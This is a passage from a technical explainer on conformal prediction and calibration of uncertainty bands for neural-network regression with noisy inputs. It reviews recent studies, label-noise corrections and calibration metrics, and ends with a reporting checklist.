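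However, the guarantee applies to labels, not to the ground truth. In the running example, q is about 22 for the ordinary network and 4.3 for the EiV network, so both bands extend 0.44 on either side of the prediction. They cover 95% of labels and practically 100% of the ground truth, but are more than twice as wide as the ground truth requires. Conformal prediction has repaired the ordinary network's band but removed the EiV band's advantage.

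A conformal band can also cover the ground truth too rarely. Suppose a network misses a peak, so that at 10% of inputs its prediction is wrong by slightly more than half the band's width. If that half-width is three times the standard deviation of the gauge's errors, these errors will put about half of the labels at those inputs inside the band. If the band covers the ground truth and nearly all labels at the other inputs, it covers about 95% of labels overall, but the ground truth at only 90% of inputs.

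*CLEAR* (2025), which presents a method for calibrating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together, also notes that a method can have perfect average coverage and still rank its uncertainties arbitrarily. For instance, a conformal band that uses the ordinary network's u does not widen where the function is steep, which is where thermometer errors matter most.

### Conformal bands for the ground truth

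The simplest way to get a conformal band for the ground truth is to calibrate on the parts measured under the microscope. The guarantee then applies to the microscope's values, which are nearly the true thicknesses. A 95% band needs at least 19 such parts, and with exactly 19 the largest score sets the width.

Another way is to remove the gauge's noise by calculation. Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, treat noisy labels as true values blurred by a known error distribution. For a given q, they estimate how often the band would contain each possible value, then reverse the blurring to estimate how often it contains the true one. They reduce q until this estimate reaches the nominal level.

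They tested this on networks that predict a person's age from medical images, with artificial noise in the calibration labels and a nominal level of 90%. Standard conformal prediction covered 96.1% of the true ages for chest X-rays and 94.1% for images of children's hands. Its q was 50% and 38% higher than with clean labels. With the correct noise level, the new method covered 90.6% and 90.1%, and its q was within about 2% of the clean value. When the assumed standard deviation was 25% too low or too high, coverage stayed between 88.5% and 91.5%.

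Cohen and colleagues did not study noisy inputs, but their derivation seems to apply to the coating factory. It requires the gauge's error to be independent of the thermometer reading once the true thickness is fixed, which holds in the noisy-input model. In the running example, the correction would reduce the half-width from 0.44 to 0.20, giving 95% average coverage of the ground truth even for the ordinary network. The engineer would need to know σy but not σx. The coverage would still be an average over inputs. Reversing a blur is also unstable when the gauge's noise is large compared with the errors of interest, as it is here.

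### When conditions change after calibration

The guarantee holds only while new data resemble the calibration data. Suppose the factory installs a thermometer with σx = 0.2 instead of 0.1 and keeps the old network and bands. The conformal band's coverage of labels falls from 95% to 88%. The narrower band's coverage of the ground truth falls further, from 95% to 68%, because gauge noise doesn't make up most of its width, as it does for the conformal band.

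Noise that differs between observations is a problem even without such a change. Giertych and colleagues handle it in planet data by dividing each squared residual by its estimated variance, which makes the scores approximately exchangeable. They assume only that the measurement variances lie between known limits, and use the midpoint. They report coverage close to nominal in simulations, but the simulated limits were narrow. The input-noise variance was 0.067x² and the midpoint 0.065x², a difference of 3%, so the simulations barely test how the method performs when the noise estimates are poor.

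In simulations from *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024), the proposed model-based intervals varied less than the corresponding conformal intervals, even when the method assumed the wrong distribution for the true inputs.

No conformal study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure coverage of g(ζ) from noisy inputs. The closest, *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026), uses cheap air-quality sensors to predict a reference analyser's reading of pollutant concentration. The method allows pollution levels and weather to change after calibration, but assumes that the sensors still respond the same way to a given concentration in given weather.

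Under that assumption, new sensor readings contain information about how pollution has changed, even without new reference measurements. In one of Choi's examples, the reading is twice the concentration plus noise, so if readings in a new place average 2, the average concentration there must be 1. The method estimates the distribution of concentrations that best explains the new readings, then gives more weight to calibration examples whose concentrations are common in that distribution.

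On the real air-quality data, the method improved coverage when Choi constructed the changes to satisfy the assumption, though the intervals became longer. Coverage was substantially too low when Choi calibrated on spring and predicted autumn, or calibrated on one year and predicted the next. Choi notes that ageing or recalibration can alter a sensor's response. The method corrects for a change in what the sensor measures, but not for a change in its noise.

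Changing the population can reduce coverage even more. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied conformal prediction to five models that classify patients as having kidney disease or not. With a target of 90%, coverage was between 80% and 98% on the original test data, but only 21% to 25% on patients from another database.

### How far calibration measures agree

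Besides coverage, researchers use many other measures of whether a network's predicted uncertainty matches its errors. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues, August 2025) compared these measures using ensembles of five networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets.

The measures fell into two main groups that often gave conflicting results. The first contained RMSE, the average stated uncertainty and scores such as the log score, the CRPS and the interval score. Measures in the second group compare actual with nominal coverage at several levels or within groups of predictions. On one real data set, the ensemble scored as highly reliable on the first group but worst of all on the second.

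Wibbeke and colleagues then applied four methods for correcting the stated uncertainties. For nearly every combination of method and data set, at least one measure improved while another got worse. A researcher could therefore make almost any correction look successful by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

To find out which measures were right, they generated predictions with known uncertainty and damaged them deliberately. Two measures detected the damage most dependably. The coverage width-based criterion multiplies the average width of the bands by a penalty that grows exponentially as coverage falls below nominal. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) sorts predictions into groups with similar stated uncertainty and averages

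|stated uncertainty − RMSE| / stated uncertainty

over the groups. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE because it has no penalty setting to choose and can detect local problems. They advise using at least 500 to 1,000 test cases.

Their evidence against the CRPS and the interval score is less convincing. In one test, they reduced every stated standard deviation by 10% and said a measure detected the change only if its value moved by more than 3%. For normal errors, that reduction lowers the coverage of a 95% band to 92%, but it worsens the expected CRPS by only 0.3% and the interval score by 2%. Both scores are still better with the correct standard deviations, but the difference is smaller than the 3% threshold.

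In another test, they multiplied all predictions by 0.9, and most scores in the first group improved. The improvement may have been real, because the original predictions scattered around the true values, and shrinking such predictions towards their mean can make them more accurate. For instance, if the true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the prediction errors have standard deviation 0.5, the shrinkage reduces the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.21.

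On real data, all of these measures use labels, so none of them solves the problem of noisy inputs. In the running example, the ordinary and EiV networks have the same total uncertainty for labels, equal to their RMSE, so ENCE is zero for both. Measured against the ground truth, ENCE would be 4.1 for the ordinary band and zero for the EiV band.

### What to report

A reader can judge a band on noisy inputs only if the report states:

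- **The target.** Say whether the band is for the ground truth, the function at the measured input, the average outcome or a new label, and which variances it includes.
- **The noise assumed, and its source.** Give σx for each input and σy, and say whether they come from repeats, a reference instrument, a data sheet or a guess. Include the number of repeats and the results for other plausible values of σx.
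- **RMSE.** Say whether it is against labels or reference values, and give the ordinary network's RMSE for comparison.
- **Coverage at several levels.** Give at least 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, and name what the band was supposed to contain. If the ground truth came from a simulation, describe how its function and noise were chosen.
- **Width.** Give the average width of the 95% band in the units of the outcome, and show how it varies across inputs.
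- **The number of runs.** Count retrained networks separately from test cases, say whether each run used new training data, and give the standard error of the coverage.
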